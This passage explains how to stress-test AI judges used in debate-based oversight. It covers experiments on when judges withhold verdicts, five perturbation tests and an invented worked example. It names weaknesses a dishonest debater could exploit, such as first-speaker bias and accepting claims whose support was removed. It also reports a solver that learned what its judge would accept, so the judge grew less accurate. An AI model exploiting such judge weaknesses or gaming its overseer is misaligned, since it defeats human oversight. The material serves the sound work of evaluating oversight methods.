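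The models had often detected the conflict. When Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims to which it had given a definite answer. The labels treated as correct are open to doubt, because Xu did not finish a planned independent check of them.

The instructions described in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. When Xu instead only named the four possible answers, the models gave definite verdicts on 59 to 64 per cent of the conflicting claims. The evidence was the same, so the wording alone changed many of the verdicts.

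Xu also tried a panel of three judges. Under majority voting, the panel gave definite verdicts on 19 per cent of the conflicting claims, and in about half of these cases the majority had overruled a judge who wanted to withhold a verdict. Letting any one judge insist on "conflicting" reduced the share of definite verdicts to 10 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on clear claims from 78 to 67 per cent.

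None of these experiments changes who must prove what while keeping the arguments the same. Xu's comparison comes closest, but it changes only the description of the possible verdicts and involves no debaters. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary training runs, which did no better than training without a critic.

### Five changes to the same debate

A designer can test a judge by changing one thing at a time in a finished debate. The designer needs some debates in which the proponent's evidence clearly meets the standard of proof and others in which the evidence is evenly balanced. People who know the subject should sort the debates into these two groups beforehand.

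| Change | What a sound judge does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the speaking order | Gives the same verdict | The verdict follows the first or last speaker |
| Add irrelevant points to one side | Gives the same verdict | The longer side gains |
| Remove the support for a key claim | Finds the claim "not shown" | The claim still stands, or the judge calls it false |
| Insert a loaded question | Gives the same verdict | The judge treats the question's assumptions as facts |
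| Move the burden to the other side | Changes the verdict only where the evidence is balanced | The verdict never changes, or changes even where the evidence is strong |

If a test swaps the order of the speeches, the debaters should write them at the same time, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Otherwise a speech that replies to an earlier one will make no sense when it comes first. The test should also swap the names of the sides. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) swapped both the order and the names for 200 news items, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same and how far the scores moved.

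Points added as padding must be true but irrelevant to the question. In a debate about whether an update fixed a hospital pump, the proponent might mention the pump's colour, its weight and the year the company was founded. A point that gave the judge another reason to trust the pump would spoil the test. The designer should also pad the opponent's side in a separate version, since a judge might favour one side regardless of how long its argument is.

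For the third change, the designer deletes the pump's test results but leaves the sentence saying that the update worked. This test is worth running twice, once with an opponent that points out the missing results and once with an opponent that says nothing. A judge that catches the omission only when the opponent points it out is relying on the opponent, which is correct only if an unrebutted argument stands under the debate's rules.

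The loaded question could be "When did the company stop hiding the wrong doses?", asked in a debate that contains no evidence that the company hid anything. A second version of the debate adds the company's reply that it never hid any. The judge should treat both versions alike, because the critic hasn't supported the accusation in either.

The last change needs a stated standard of proof. Suppose the standard is a probability of 0.75, and the judge assigns probability p to the claim that the update worked. If the proponent must prove that it worked, the claim succeeds when p is at least 0.75. If the opponent must prove that it did not, the claim succeeds unless p is 0.25 or less. Moving the burden should therefore change the verdict only when p lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

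Telling the judge who has the burden of proof provides no evidence about whether the claim is true, so it should never change p, the judge's probability that the claim is true. To check this, the designer should ask for a probability as well as a verdict. If p rises when the opponent has the burden, the judge is treating the instruction as a hint about the right answer.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a designer has 100 debates about repairs to hospital equipment, 50 with strong evidence for the proponent and 50 with balanced evidence. The proponent speaks first and must prove that the repair worked, to a standard of 75 per cent. The judge accepts the claim in all 50 debates with strong evidence, but also in 30 of the 50 with balanced evidence, where it should have found "not shown".

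A model judge may give different verdicts on the same debate, so the designer first runs it on the same 100 debates again. Four verdicts change, two in each direction.

| Change | Verdicts that should change | Verdicts that did change |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent speaks first | 0 of 100 | 16: 13 towards the opponent, 3 towards the proponent |
| Eight irrelevant points for the proponent | 0 of 100 | 10: 9 towards the proponent, 1 towards the opponent |
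| Key support removed from the strong cases | 50 of 50 | 31 |
| Loaded question to the proponent | 0 of 100 | 7: 6 towards the opponent, 1 towards the proponent |
| Burden moved to the opponent, strong cases | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Burden moved to the opponent, balanced cases | 50 of 50 | 12, all towards the proponent |

The judge favours the first speaker. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, as would one as uneven as the 9 to 1 split after padding. A split as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur about 12 per cent of the time, so the designer needs more debates before drawing a conclusion about loaded questions.

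When the proponent lost his key evidence, the judge still accepted 19 of 50 claims (38 per cent). This error is more serious than the judge's preference for the first speaker, because a dishonest proponent could win without offering any support.

In the last row, a perfect judge would have changed 50 verdicts, because none of the balanced claims should succeed when the proponent bears the burden and all 50 should stand when the opponent bears it. With the burden on the proponent, this judge wrongly accepted 30 claims (60 per cent, where the correct figure was 0), which left only 20 verdicts that could change in the proponent's favour. It changed 12 of those when the burden moved to the opponent, which brought acceptance to 84 per cent, where the correct figure was 100.

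The judge's probabilities help to explain why it accepts claims when the evidence is balanced. If it gives such a claim a probability of about 50 per cent and still accepts it, it isn't applying the standard of proof. If it gives the claim 80 per cent, it is misreading the evidence, and a clearer instruction about the burden of proof won't help.

If the debaters are still training, the designer should repeat the test with arguments from the latest debaters. The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues never changed, but its verdicts became less accurate as the solver working without a critic learned what the judge would accept.
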